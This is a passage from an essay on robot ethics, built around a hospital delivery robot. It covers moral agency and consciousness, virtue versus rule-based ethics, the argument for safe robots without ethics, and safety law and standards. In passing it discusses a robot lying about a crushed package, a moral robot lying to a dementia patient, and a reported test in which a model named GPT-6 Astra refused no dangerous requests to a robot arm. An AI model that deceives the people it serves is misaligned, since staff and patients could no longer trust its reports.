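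They rely on an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann, a philosopher, works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth has thought hard about her life over many years and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. He hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values without her knowledge. Beth now works as Ann does, enjoys it, and completely approves of her new life when she reflects on it. The two women are alike in every relevant psychological respect, but Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's history.

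Unlike Beth, who lost her own values, a robot has none of its own to lose. Mele covers this case too. He imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain values from the start that it cannot get rid of, and he calls such values compelled. According to Hakli and Mäkelä, robots are in the same position, and learning doesn't free them. For example, without a reward function, a score that it tries to raise, a robot that learns by reinforcement would have no motive to do anything, including learn. Its designers supply that function, and everything the robot learns afterwards depends on it. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast this with an imagined mercenary who took his values from a tyrannical father, comes to feel uncomfortable with killing, gives up nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. They find it hard to imagine a robot doing the same.

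This gives Hakli and Mäkelä an answer to Sullins. Outside causes may well determine human characters too, but they think the kind of cause matters, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. But they also say, following Mele, that compulsion needn't come from an agent. Evolution gave human infants hunger, fear and attachment to their parents before they could choose anything, and few adults can shed all of these. The argument therefore applies to robots and not to humans only if people can revise enough of what they start with and robots cannot. A robot built around a single score seems unable to do this, but it is less clear that the same is true of every robot anyone might build. Hakli and Mäkelä offer their argument as support for a common intuition rather than as a solution.

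Even if they are right, the conclusion is only about responsibility. An engineered concern for patients could still make a robot stop at the handrail every time. We might have no grounds to praise the robot for this, but we could complain to its manufacturer if it failed to stop.

### Does a moral agent have to be conscious?

Kenneth Himma demands more of a moral agent than Sullins does. On what he takes to be the general view, a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. Choosing freely means at least being the direct cause of what one does. If somebody injects you with a drug that makes you helplessly angry, you haven't freely chosen your behaviour.

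To know right from wrong, an agent has to understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and grasp basic principles, such as the one against intentionally hurting people who have done nothing to warrant it. It also has to notice which facts make a principle relevant and apply the principle correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that all of these abilities require consciousness. He also argues that moral agents are accountable, and that praise and punishment are rational responses only to a being that can feel something like pride or shame. It would therefore be irrational to censure a robot that felt nothing, however sophisticated its computing.

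Jen Semler (2025) takes the opposite view in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, that a moral agent could do without phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of an experience. Semler argues that it does need access consciousness, which a mental state has when memory and reasoning can use its contents. Acting for reasons takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and many of these have no particular feel. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country doesn't usually experience anything in believing it, yet she packs a passport for Zurich because of that belief. Wanting a marker in order to write on a whiteboard needn't feel like anything either.

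Semler next considers moral concepts, moral understanding and the capacity to respond to moral reasons. Using the right words may not be enough to have a concept. Plausibly, an agent must also be able to recombine its concepts, so that if it can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary", it can also think "cats are cute". By that standard, a hospital robot that can represent a delayed antibiotic as harmful and a blocked fire door as dangerous should also be able to represent a delayed antibiotic as dangerous. This requirement is demanding, but it does not include feeling.

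If Semler is right, a robot could have much of what Himma lists while feeling nothing. Himma's point about pride and shame is harder to answer, because it concerns how blame can affect whoever receives it. But Semler doesn't side with Sullins, and calls his criteria, like those of Floridi and Sanders, highly revisionary. More machines meet these criteria because they change the requirements for being a moral agent. That suggests part of the disagreement is about what "moral agent" means. The same robot could meet Sullins's criteria and fail Himma's, and the nurses who worked with it would know both that it reliably acted on its duties to patients and that shaming it for a failure would be pointless.

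### Abney on character and rules

Keith Abney's chapter in the 2012 collection *Robot Ethics* begins with Asimov's laws of robotics. Abney connects these laws to deontological theories, under which an agent should follow duties or rules, and consequentialist theories, under which it should bring about good results. He thinks it is difficult to guide robots with either and finds virtue ethics more helpful, because its question is "What should I be?" rather than "What should I do?"

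Abney had worked on the trouble with rules before, in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Patrick Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008), which goes through Asimov's stories and later attempts to repair his laws. A robot that may not injure anyone can still hand a person a glass of contaminated water if it doesn't know about the bacteria. Asimov added "to its knowledge" to the law, but a criminal can then divide a crime among several robots, so that one places the dynamite, another attaches a cord and another lights it, and none of them knows it is harming anybody. The law also forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction. A robot that took this clause literally would spend its time protecting people from small risks, perhaps by keeping them away from X-ray machines, and never do its job. Without the clause, a robot could start an automatic gun and then watch a bystander walk into the line of fire.

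They suspect that the biggest challenge is getting a robot to recognise when a rule applies. Suppose a robot that must protect soldiers sees somebody holding a knife over a wounded man. It has to understand a good deal about context, exceptions and human psychology to know that this person is a surgeon. A consequentialist robot avoids conflicts between rules by choosing whatever does the most good, but it has to forecast the results of every action open to it, which nobody can do.

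Abney traces the limits of ethical theories in robots to what AI researchers call the frame problem. In its broad form, this is the difficulty of getting a machine to tell which facts matter to its task. A porter pushing a trolley notices a wet floor and ignores the colour of the walls without going through a list. A robot can't check every fact about a corridor before it moves, but if it skips some, it may miss one that matters. Ethics makes the problem worse because almost any fact can become morally relevant. The hospital robot, for instance, can't tell that the linen is urgent unless something prompts it to check where the linen is going.

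*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* makes a similar criticism of machine ethics as a whole, which had not yet tackled how to give an ethical reasoner the correct input. A robot with flawless principles will still behave badly if it mistakes a man who is collapsing for one who is sitting down. The paper concludes that an ethical robot must solve the frame problem in moral matters and work out what the people around it believe and intend.

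Virtue ethics might help because virtues are settled traits, such as honesty or courage, rather than instructions for particular cases. In the tradition that goes back to Aristotle, people acquire them by practice. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) adds that practice isn't enough, because someone with a well-established character must also decide deliberately and act for the right reason. This makes a virtuous person consistent and predictable in many situations, which co-workers would value in a robot. *Machine Ethics* (2020) argues on more technical grounds that a machine that has to search through all its ethical principles will be overwhelmed in complex work such as driving or medical diagnosis, so designers should include ethical measures in the learning process that shapes its decisions.

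This probably does not solve the frame problem. A trained disposition can pick out what matters without a search, as the porter's does, but a robot may also learn to overlook whatever was missing from its training. If nobody fell during its training, it may treat a fallen patient as an obstacle to drive around.

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) raises a different objection, that virtue ethicists disagree about which traits are virtues and what each one means, while a machine needs a definite answer. It also argues that a person's character is hard to represent to a machine, whereas programmers can start right away with Immanuel Kant's formal rule to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow. But a formal rule may still be hard to apply, as in the example of the surgeon and the knife. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* describes a design for care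 robots that combines the two approaches. The robot has built-in rules, and a separate component inspired by virtue ethics can allow an action the rules don't recommend or block one they wrongly recommend.

Abney also keeps rules, giving an important place to rule utilitarianism, which favours the rules that do the most good when people generally follow them. He also wants a professional code that would give roboticists a moral education, so part of what a robot needs is morally educated engineers.

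Lin and colleagues had already argued that a military robot can choose how to reach its goals but not the goals themselves. For a Kantian, this means the robot has no real autonomy, so every question about its ethics becomes a question about its commander's. Lin and colleagues consider this a decisive reason against using Kantian ethics for such robots, and they note that the same would hold for any other robot that people use as a slave. The hospital robot is in that position because the pharmacy and the stores set its errands, so a strict Kantian could expect only the hospital to behave ethically.

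Abney ends his chapter with moral personhood and agency, and a preference for virtue ethics raises the question of whether a robot would need emotions. *Automated Kantian Ethics* points out that virtue ethicists disagree about which feelings must accompany a virtuous act. Hakli and Mäkelä report that Raffaele Rodogno considers feelings essential, because he thinks understanding that something is wrong consists partly in having certain moral feelings and knowing when they are justified. On this view, a robot without emotions could imitate a kind nurse in every detail and still not be kind, or even understand kindness. A less demanding virtue ethicist could require only steady dispositions to act well, which engineers can at least try to build. In the collection's epilogue, Abney and Gianmarco Veruggio ask when a machine becomes a moral agent, and the review of *Robot Ethics* in Notre Dame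 Philosophical Reviews remarks that many of the contributors allude to this question but none really seems to have solved it.

### Asaro's scale

Asaro doesn't think robot ethics has to wait for an answer. He opens by asking whether a robot given conflicting orders by two people should obey its owner, or the more powerful person, or the one whose request is more ethical. People face such choices too and decide for themselves how to settle them, but a robot's designers choose its method. Even if the robot learns its ethics, the designers are responsible for how well the learning works.

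Asaro says that ethics in robotics can mean the ethics of the people who design and use robots, the ethical systems inside the robots, or the ethics of how people and robots treat each other. He thinks these belong together because the underlying issue in each is how to distribute moral responsibility among people and machines. He therefore thinks we should judge the whole arrangement, which he calls a socio-technical system. For a hospital delivery robot, that would include its makers, the hospital managers, the nurses who load it and the rules about who may give it orders.

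Within such a system a robot can have more or less moral agency. Asaro rejects a simple division into moral and amoral agents, pointing out that society already treats children as something in between. His scale looks like this when we apply it to a hospital robot that has one dose of a scarce drug and requests from two wards:

| Place on the scale | What marks it | The hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
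| Amoral machine | It extends what people do, as a car does | A porter steers it to the ward he has chosen |
| Moral significance | Its choices carry moral weight, however it makes them | It serves whichever ward asked first |
| Moral intelligence | It reasons with values or principles that designers gave it | It compares how badly each patient needs the drug |
| Dynamic moral intelligence | It learns new ethical lessons or develops its own ethical system | It notices that it has neglected patients who can't speak up, and corrects for this |
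| Full moral agency | It has rights and is responsible for its actions | It answers for its choice itself |

A robot can reach moral significance without any built-in ethics. Even a pair of dice could do so, because the moral weight lies in the choice rather than in what makes it. Designers would add ethical reasoning only to get better decisions than dice or a rigid policy would give. Asaro thought the technology of 2006 made rudimentary dynamic moral intelligence possible. He considered this a more sophisticated kind of moral intelligence, but well short of full agency, which might also require consciousness, the ability to feel pain, the ability to evaluate one's own ethical system, or something else. Moor's classification of ethical machines is similar. Winfield sees a huge gulf before the last of Moor's kinds, whereas Asaro expects robots to move slowly into jobs that require more and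 more moral judgement.

Asaro argues that we should first want robots not to harm people, people's feelings, property, the environment or the robots themselves. The moral status of robots comes second. Ordinary safe design can prevent harm from simple machines, but more complex ones need more sophisticated safety controls. A self-driving car is technically advanced but "morally simplistic", because if engineers design it well and it works as designed, nobody should get hurt. It needs no ethical theory as long as its work doesn't require it to recognise anything as a moral issue. Robots that take part in human social life need more. We might expect them not to lie, cheat or steal, even if we don't expect people to behave morally towards them.

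Asaro would begin with the law when deciding who is responsible for a robot's mistakes. Philosophers have no generally accepted moral theory, but courts routinely settle questions of responsibility. They can make a company pay for a badly designed product without first deciding whether a company has a mind. He also expects legal requirements to be the first thing that forces engineers to build ethical robots. The law is a better guide to who should pay after an accident than to what a robot should do in an unforeseen situation, but it keeps attention on people while moral theory remains unsettled.

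Asaro worries mainly that people will be tempted to treat robots as moral agents too early, and then to avoid responsibility for what they do through the machines. Institutional policies already have some of this effect, since a clerk who follows the rules doesn't have to defend the decision. A hospital that builds its policy for scarce drugs into a robot enforces one view of fairness, and reasonable people may disagree with it. Asaro wants them to be able to challenge the policy and to hold both the hospital and the manufacturer to account. Sullins worries more that we might recognise too late that a machine deserves to be treated as a moral agent. For the robots in hospitals now, Asaro's risk is more pressing, because patients can already suffer from it.

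Asaro also criticises Colin Allen and his colleagues for treating artificial moral agents as an independent engineering problem, as if the aim were a general-purpose moral reasoner. He would rather look for real moral problems in limited kinds of work. Allen and Wallach later accepted a related criticism in their chapter of *Robot Ethics*, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes, admitting that they should have thought more about the settings in which robots operate and about people's responsibility for designing them.

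### What each would ask of the hospital robot

Sullins would look at how the robot behaves when its orders conflict. Suppose it refuses to turn back for the linen and tells the stores manager that a patient is waiting for an antibiotic. A fixed list of priorities could explain that. But if on another day it turns back because it has found out that surgeons need the linen, and pages someone else to take the antibiotic, the staff would find it hard to explain its behaviour without crediting it with intentions and a sense of its duty to patients. If it kept behaving this way, it would be on its way to passing all three tests. If it never passed them, Sullins wouldn't ban it from the wards, but its owners and operators would have to take most of the blame for its mistakes.

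A robot can pass Sullins's tests for moral agency and still behave badly. If it told the pharmacist a careful lie about the crushed package, it would look deliberate and calculating, which would help it pass the intention test.

Abney's preference for character fits the crushed package better. Even if no one has written a rule about open drawers and door frames, an honest robot would report the damage. It would also need to be attentive enough to treat the man at the handrail as a person in difficulty, and to tell whether he is falling or only resting. Its designers would have to find a way to train these dispositions and check that they persist in corridors the robot has never seen. The professional code that Abney wants would make this part of the designers' own moral duty.

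Asaro would ask less of the robot itself and more of the people and institutions responsible for it. Good brakes can keep it from hitting the visitor who is looking at a phone. To settle the conflicting orders, the hospital needs a policy that is based on patients' needs and that staff can question. The robot needs only enough ethical reasoning to apply that policy to deliveries. When it damages a package, it must not lie, and its records should help people work out whether the manufacturer, the hospital or whoever left the drawer open is at fault.

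The stumbling patient is a harder case for Asaro. A robot that rolls past the man doesn't itself harm him, so a rule against doing harm wouldn't make it stop. But a hospital has a duty of care to its patients, and Asaro judges the robot and the hospital together. The managers could require any machine in their corridors to stop and call a nurse when somebody is in trouble, and they would be responsible if it didn't.

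## The case for safe robots without ethics

If a hospital's managers must answer for whatever their delivery robot does, perhaps good engineering is enough and the robot needs no ethics of its own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make the most detailed argument for this view in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about a situation without a person's direct input, and about more than safety and security. They examine the reasons machine ethicists had given for building one and find none of them good enough. They conclude that the burden of proof is on the builders, though they don't try to prove that nobody should ever build one. Until the builders meet that burden, they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

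Two papers reply to the critique point by point. *Making Moral Machines* is by Formosa, a philosopher, and Ryan, a computer scientist. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) has eight contributors, including the Andersons and Winfield, who answer separately and often disagree. All eight think research on artificial moral agents is worthwhile, but Winfield doubts that it would be wise to use them in the real world.

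Few writers take a firm side on whether to develop moral machines. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues surveyed ten papers published between 2017 and 2024 and found one openly in favour, two clearly against and seven neutral. A single reviewer chose the papers, partly by following citations, so the count is only a rough guide.

### Moral situations and moral roles

Early in their critique, van Wynsberghe and Robbins challenge Scheutz's claim that any ordinary decision can become morally charged. If a robot needs moral reasoning whenever it could harm somebody, then so do the factory robots that have already injured and killed people. The harm needn't be physical, since a hacker who gets personal data from a household device can use it to stalk or blackmail the owner. Fridges, alarm clocks and kettles would then need ethics too, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins consider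 untenable.

They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A heart monitor in an intensive care ward operates where lives are at stake, and a therapy dog in a care home may too, but nobody expects either to reflect on what it ought to do. Another example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether someone is having a heart attack. The operator sees the estimate and decides what to do, so the moral role remains with a person.

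Machine ethicists had also argued that moral machines are inevitable because robots are bound to enter hospitals and armies. The critique accepts that robots will enter such places but holds that giving them moral roles there is a choice, and Corti shows that people can choose otherwise. Robots without such roles are like the hospital's microwaves and coffee machines, which nobody thinks need moral reasoning.

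Fabio Fossa, one of the contributors to the joint response, doubts that people can make this choice separately from the decision to automate. If a human uses moral judgement in a job, automating the whole job hands that judgement to the machine too. With Corti, people still do most of the work, so it is not a counterexample. A machine that replaced the operators altogether would take on their moral role, whether or not anyone intended it to. We could forbid such automation, or program machines to freeze when a moral question comes up, but Fossa points out that they would then lose much of their appeal.

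A porter who carries medicines also decides whose errand comes first and stops when a patient stumbles. By Fossa's test, a hospital that replaces the porter with a robot either hands those judgements to the robot or loses them. The hospital could instead divide the job so that the robot carries things and a person makes the decisions. That can work for the antibiotic and the linen, but it is harder when the robot is the only witness to an accident.

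Alejandro Rosas, another contributor, argues that the healthcare robots of 2019 could do without moral reasoning, because a patient's needs are facts and programmers can write rules that connect those facts to the right actions without programming any ethical principle into the robot. He thinks robots will need explicit ethics once they can learn about any subject, including social relationships, and move around freely. The language models that now steer humanoids contain a great deal of information about social life, so his condition is closer to being met than when he wrote.

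### Guards, sensors and limits on use

Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and cookers have lights to warn that the hob is hot. People also restrict where they use dangerous things, for example by not lighting barbecues indoors. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that machine ethicists are the first to propose moral reasoning as a solution to a safety problem. They add that ethics concerns rights, values and the good life, so preventing harm doesn't make a machine moral. They want makers who aim to build a safe robot to call it safe, because calling it moral invites people to believe that it cares about them, which may help to sell it but deceives them.

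They propose the same remedy for robots too complex to predict. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, may not know its next move, but this endangers nobody because it only plays Go.

Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs only to be safe. They think the choice between safety and ethics is a false one for some other machines, and they describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough:

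- The robot could allow harm by doing nothing. A safe robot won't knock you into a river, but it won't try to pull you out either.
- The robot must weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robot triage nurse would if there were too little medicine for everyone.
- Safety conflicts with another value. A robot designed only to keep a patient safe might try to make her take her medicine after she has decided not to.

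Even in these cases, they say, a robot needs moral reasoning only if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. Their main example is a self-driving car in an emergency, when there is no time to consult anyone.

Fossa gives an example of safety conflicting with another value. A patient who is very weak but of sound judgement decides to stop eating and let herself die. Her robot carer keeps feeding her, without ever hurting her. Its safety record would be perfect, yet many people consider such treatment a serious wrong, and better guards or sensors would not prevent it.

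Robbins later developed the idea of restricting robots under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher washes dishes inside a box, so it can't hit anybody with a plate, as a humanoid robot at a sink might. Formosa and Ryan report his suggestion that self-driving cars would need separate zones with special markings and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. They reply that this could leave everyone outside the zones exposed to more dangerous human drivers, and that a car inside a zone could still break down in front of another. A hospital could envelop its deliveries by building a service corridor that only robots use. None of the four situations would then arise, but the robot would be kept apart from people, like an industrial robot in a cage, and would no longer be a co-worker.

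Adam Poulsen, who studies care robots, proposes a compromise in which safety always comes first and the robot makes ethical choices only within the limits that safety sets. An autonomous wheelchair might let an impatient user steer because independence matters to her, but take back control if she is about to hit someone. This compromise gives van Wynsberghe and Robbins much of what they want, but it doesn't help when every action is unsafe for somebody, as in the triage nurse's case.

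### The algorithm, the designer or the process

One premise of the argument from trust is that people cooperate with a self-directed machine only if they trust it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that public acceptance doesn't make a technology acceptable, since people put up with phone apps that invade their privacy. They then use Baier's distinction between trust and reliance to argue that we only rely on objects, because we don't normally ascribe intentions to them or feel betrayed by them. So if machine ethicists want the public to trust moral robots, they should explain who or what people are supposed to trust.

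People could place their trust in the algorithm, the designer or the development process. To earn trust in an algorithm, its makers would have to let others examine it, along with the decisions they made and the alternatives they rejected. Designers could follow a published code of conduct. Standards and certificates could cover the development process, much as the Fairtrade label certifies how a product was made. These measures give people better grounds for trust without requiring the robot to reason about right and wrong.

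Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also accuse machine ethicists of inconsistency for saying both that robots need ethics because nobody can predict what complex machines will do, and that ethics will lead people to trust those machines. They argue that one can't expect a machine to be both unpredictable and trustworthy. They accept that we may trust unpredictable people, but ask how much unpredictability is compatible with trust in a machine.

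Rosas replies that the danger comes from the unpredictability of a robot that understands the world but has no moral directives. Giving it such directives removes the danger and helps it earn trust, so the two arguments are compatible. The general principles that the Andersons want to give robots serve the same purpose. This seems logically right. A passenger can predict that a good driver will try not to hit anyone, even without being able to predict which way the driver will swerve.

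Machine ethicists concede that ethics might not make robots easier to trust in practice. Formosa and Ryan think people can trust the designer, the process and the robot itself, and that they can trust the robot partly by understanding the values it acts on. But they accept that more autonomous systems can be harder to predict. A simple bomb explodes unless it is faulty, while a weapon with ethical constraints may hold back when it detects a child. A moral robot might also lie for a good reason, such as getting a patient with dementia to take her medicine. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust is no argument for or against moral machines in general.

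Winfield is sceptical too, and notes that nobody has run the field trials that could settle the question. He wants every robot to be able to explain its actions. An old woman should be able to ask her care robot why it did something and get a plain answer. If it is a moral robot, she should also be able to ask what it would do if she fell. If it then behaves as she expects, she may come to trust it over time, but he doubts that her trust would depend on how ethically it behaved. So two of the replies that defend research on moral machines give little support to the claim that robots need ethics to be trusted.

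### Keeping robots out of moral work

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey would first decide which jobs robots should not have. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), she says a decision needs moral competence when the situation is ambiguous, has no single correct answer, and can be judged only by someone who understands its social context. A cash machine that pays out the right sum makes no such decision, and neither does an autopilot that lands smoothly or a robot like Winfield's that keeps others out of a hole. But a classroom robot would have to decide which behaviour to punish, a robot carer which of an old person's activities to prevent, and even a robot bartender when a customer had drunk enough.

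Sharkey reviewed attempts to program or train robots to be good and found that they had succeeded only in narrow domains. She grants that further attempts would improve our understanding of ethics, but considers it more responsible to keep robots out of roles that require moral understanding for as long as they lack it. She is not persuaded by the argument that nothing in principle prevents future robots from acquiring such understanding, because there is little evidence that they will.

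Some of Sharkey's evidence is out of date. She cited the view that robots lacked a robust understanding of natural language, but language models can now make robots carry out plain instructions. Still, a robot that understands an order may not be able to judge whether to follow it. GPT-6 Astra refused none of the dangerous requests in the robot-arm test, which supports her caution, although better-supervised robots refuse far more.

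Her policy has drawbacks that the joint response emphasises. Many countries are short of carers, and keeping a robot out of an old man's home doesn't get him a carer. The Andersons think it is better to build a machine that can help him, provided it behaves ethically. They too would keep robots out of decisions that divide ethicists, so they differ from Sharkey only on cases where nearly everyone agrees. Formosa and Ryan likewise see reasons for caution in care and war, but not for keeping moral machines out of every kind of work.

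Another difficulty is that restricting robots' jobs doesn't cover situations that arise by accident. A manager who followed Sharkey's advice could let the hospital robot carry linen, since that isn't moral work. The manager can refuse to let it decide which patients get a scarce drug, but can't stop people from falling in a corridor the robot is using.

### Tools and their owners

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson considers it a mistake to look for ethics in a robot. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) uses "slaves" to mean servants that are owned but are not people. Humans design, make, own and operate robots, and they determine a robot's goals either directly or indirectly, by specifying how it learns. A robot is therefore a tool, and any damage it does is ordinarily the operator's fault, or the manufacturer's if it was badly made. She thinks we should talk about "machines operated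 correctly within the limits we set for them" instead of machines that make ethical decisions.

In 2011 the EPSRC, a British research council, adopted similar principles for robotics, which Bryson helped to write. IJCAI's *Ethics panel* lists among them that humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and that it should be possible to say who is legally responsible for any robot. Bryson's later paper *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* argues that societies choose what moral status to give their artefacts, and that we are obliged not to build AI to which we would owe obligations.

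Bryson's practical worry is that institutions will use machines to lower the standard of responsibility they have to meet. She describes a railway station without staff. Its machines may sell tickets in more languages than a clerk in a small rural station could speak. But if the six o'clock train on Sunday morning fails to stop, nobody is there to apologise and arrange a taxi so that you catch your flight. The company now provides only what it was willing to pay for a machine to do, instead of what a reasonable person could do for you.

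The station example also supports the other side. Every machine there works safely, and the company that owns them is easy to identify, but the passenger still misses the flight. Knowing whom to blame afterwards doesn't replace the help a member of staff would have given. A hospital that held Bryson's view of robots would be responsible for the man at the handrail, and to meet that responsibility it would have to post somebody in the corridor or make sure that the robot called for help.

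Formosa and Ryan see no conflict between owning a robot and giving it some moral skill. A car that could weigh harms in a crash would have no consciousness and no claim to rights, so people could still treat it as a tool. The law could require manufacturers or owners to pay for what such machines do, just as it can hold people responsible for their dogs. The Andersons, too, want the blame to fall on designers and builders. Bryson's remaining objection is that talk of moral machines makes it easier for people to avoid blame. Sharkey shares this worry and wants writers to limit their use of words such as "ethical" and "caring" for robots. That is a reason to choose words carefully, but designers still have to decide what a robot should do when a patient falls.

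### Whether "safe" can leave values out

An engineer might tell the hospital robot to choose the safe option when its orders about the antibiotic and the linen conflict. If "safe" means that the robot hits nobody, both options are safe and the instruction doesn't help it choose. If "safe" includes the patient waiting for the antibiotic, someone must decide how much a half-hour delay matters. The delay could be trivial for a patient with a mild infection and dangerous for one with sepsis. Comparing that harm with the harm from late linen requires a value judgement about whose risk counts and how much.

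Even choosing the robot's speed involves a value judgment. If a robot at full speed would bump into somebody once a month, usually without hurting them, and at half speed only once a year, but would then deliver urgent medicines six minutes later, nobody could measure which speed is safer overall without first deciding how to weigh collisions against delays. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which sets out how to write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and what counts as tolerable depends partly on society's values.

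Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also call safety a value, so this doesn't refute them. One of their own examples is more awkward for their position. A woman has been drinking at home with her partner, who becomes violent. She runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine won't start. They use the case to show how hard it is to say what a moral machine should do. But the breathalyser is the sort of device they recommend, a fixed safety feature with no ethics, and it traps her. Formosa and Ryan ask why that should be better than a car that could at least consider her reasons. Poulsen supports moral machines but would not put one in a breathalyser, because either decision could cause harm.

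So people cannot keep values out of a safe robot, but they can make many of the value judgements themselves before it starts work. A hospital can rank its deliveries by medical urgency and program the robot to page a pharmacist whenever two orders conflict. A delivery robot can usually stop and wait a minute or two for an answer, while a car about to crash has no time to ask. By Formosa and Ryan's own condition, the delivery robot therefore needs moral reasoning less than a self-driving car does. The difficulty is getting it to recognise when it should ask. It can easily detect a conflict between two spoken orders, but it is much harder to detect that an order would harm a third person whom nobody has mentioned, and a robot that paged someone about every doubt would soon exhaust the staff.

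### What the law and standards require

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished application, from design and installation to maintenance and disposal (ISO, 2025). Both parts cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

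The new edition requires manufacturers to provide more than 20 safety functions, where the 2011 edition required only a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists among the changes two classes of robot with different requirements, a test for the maximum force that robots in the first class can exert, and rules on cybersecurity. The revision also adds requirements for robots that collaborate directly with people. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* reports that the responsible working group advises against the word "cobot", because the application is collaborative, not the robot. Any robot can work beside people if the equipment around it is right. This is close to Asaro's view that we should judge the whole arrangement and not the machine alone.

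The standard does not cover healthcare, service robots to which the public has access, or the hazards that come from mounting a robot on a mobile platform. The hospital robot has no arm, travels on wheels and meets visitors, so its manufacturer would have to look for guidance elsewhere, for example in the standards for driverless trucks and personal care robots.

Cutting the power stops a factory robot arm, but it may make a two-legged humanoid fall on someone nearby. ISO has been developing another standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance.

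ISO standards are voluntary, but in the EU they can carry legal weight. The European version of Part 1, published in March 2025, is linked to the Machinery Directive of 2006. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that machines built to the standard meet the corresponding legal requirements. In 2023 the EU adopted a Machinery Regulation to replace the directive from January 2027. Under the regulation, besides preventing collisions, manufacturers must take account of the psychological stress that working with a machine can cause. Where relevant, they must also make machines with self-evolving behaviour respond appropriately to people and tell their operators what they are about to do and why.

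The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Reiter and colleagues add that the Act, like various American proposals, often leaves unclear who is liable when a machine's own decision causes harm.

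Of the four situations in the hospital, these rules clearly cover only the visitor who steps out while looking at a phone. Machine safety law exists mainly to prevent machines from hitting people, even if ISO 10218 isn't the standard that applies to this robot. It doesn't cover the conflicting orders, because a late antibiotic is not a hazard of the machine in the way that a moving arm is. The hospital still has its ordinary duties to its patients, but those duties don't determine which order the robot should follow.

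The rules barely cover the crushed package. If the AI Act's record-keeping duties applied to the robot, its logs might help an investigator work out what happened. The Machinery Regulation's requirement to explain covers what a machine is about to do, not what it has already done. The robot did not cause the patient to stumble, so machine safety rules do not require it to stop for him. A robot could comply with all these rules while giving the pharmacist a false answer and rolling past the man at the handrail.

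## The case for a standard below the human one

A hospital could prevent both of those failures without giving its robot anything like a porter's conscience. It could program the robot always to report what its sensors recorded, and to stop and page a nurse whenever somebody seems to be in trouble. The robot would not judge whether the ward treats its patients fairly, and it would be no use to a grieving family, but most of the staff would probably still accept it in the corridor.

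Philosophy Now's *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics* defends a general version of this position. It grants that robots won't be full ethical agents for the foreseeable future, but argues that people urgently need to make them behave in ways that adequately approximate morally acceptable human behaviour. It calls this "paraethics". How close robots must come depends on what "adequately" means, and there are reasons to think they can fall well short of a person.

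A porter needs a wide range of moral abilities partly because a porter's working life includes gossip, rivalries and friendships, which the delivery robot's job doesn't involve. The robot also works among people, who can supply much of the judgement it lacks if it tells them when it needs help. A standard that no available robot can meet also harms people, such as the patient whose medicine arrives late because the hospital has too few porters. So a robot might need some ethical competence, because safety rules leave gaps, but only as much as its job and surroundings demand.

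### Ways to lower the standard

People who agree that a robot may fall short of a person can still have very different robots in mind. A standard can be lower in at least six ways, and we already make each of these allowances for some people:

| What the standard leaves out | The delivery robot | Someone who gets a similar allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Some situations | It must behave well in corridors and lifts, but not at a bedside | A temporary porter who works on one floor |
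| Some norms | It gives way to trolleys, but doesn't know to keep its distance from a family that has just had bad news | A newcomer from another country |
| Helping unasked | It pages a nurse for the man at the handrail only if he asks | A courier from an outside firm, perhaps |
| Justifying itself | It reports that it crushed the package, but can't defend travelling with a drawer open | A worker who doesn't speak the staff's language |
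| Deciding hard cases | It pages someone when its orders conflict | A trainee nurse |
| Blame | Staff complain to the hospital or the manufacturer | A small child |

So there is no single human standard for the robot to fall below, but no adult worker gets all six allowances at once. The trainee who refers hard decisions to a senior nurse must still help a patient who falls, and the courier must still answer honestly when asked about a damaged parcel.

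A designer can't simply grant the robot all six either. To refer hard cases to a person, it has to know enough norms to recognise them. If it can't justify its actions, it has to keep a record that lets somebody else do so. It also needs a default action while it waits for an answer. If it parks with the antibiotic until the pharmacist rings back, the patient gets the drug later than if it had carried on to the ward. Whoever programs that default decides in advance what the robot does in every hard case when nobody answers.

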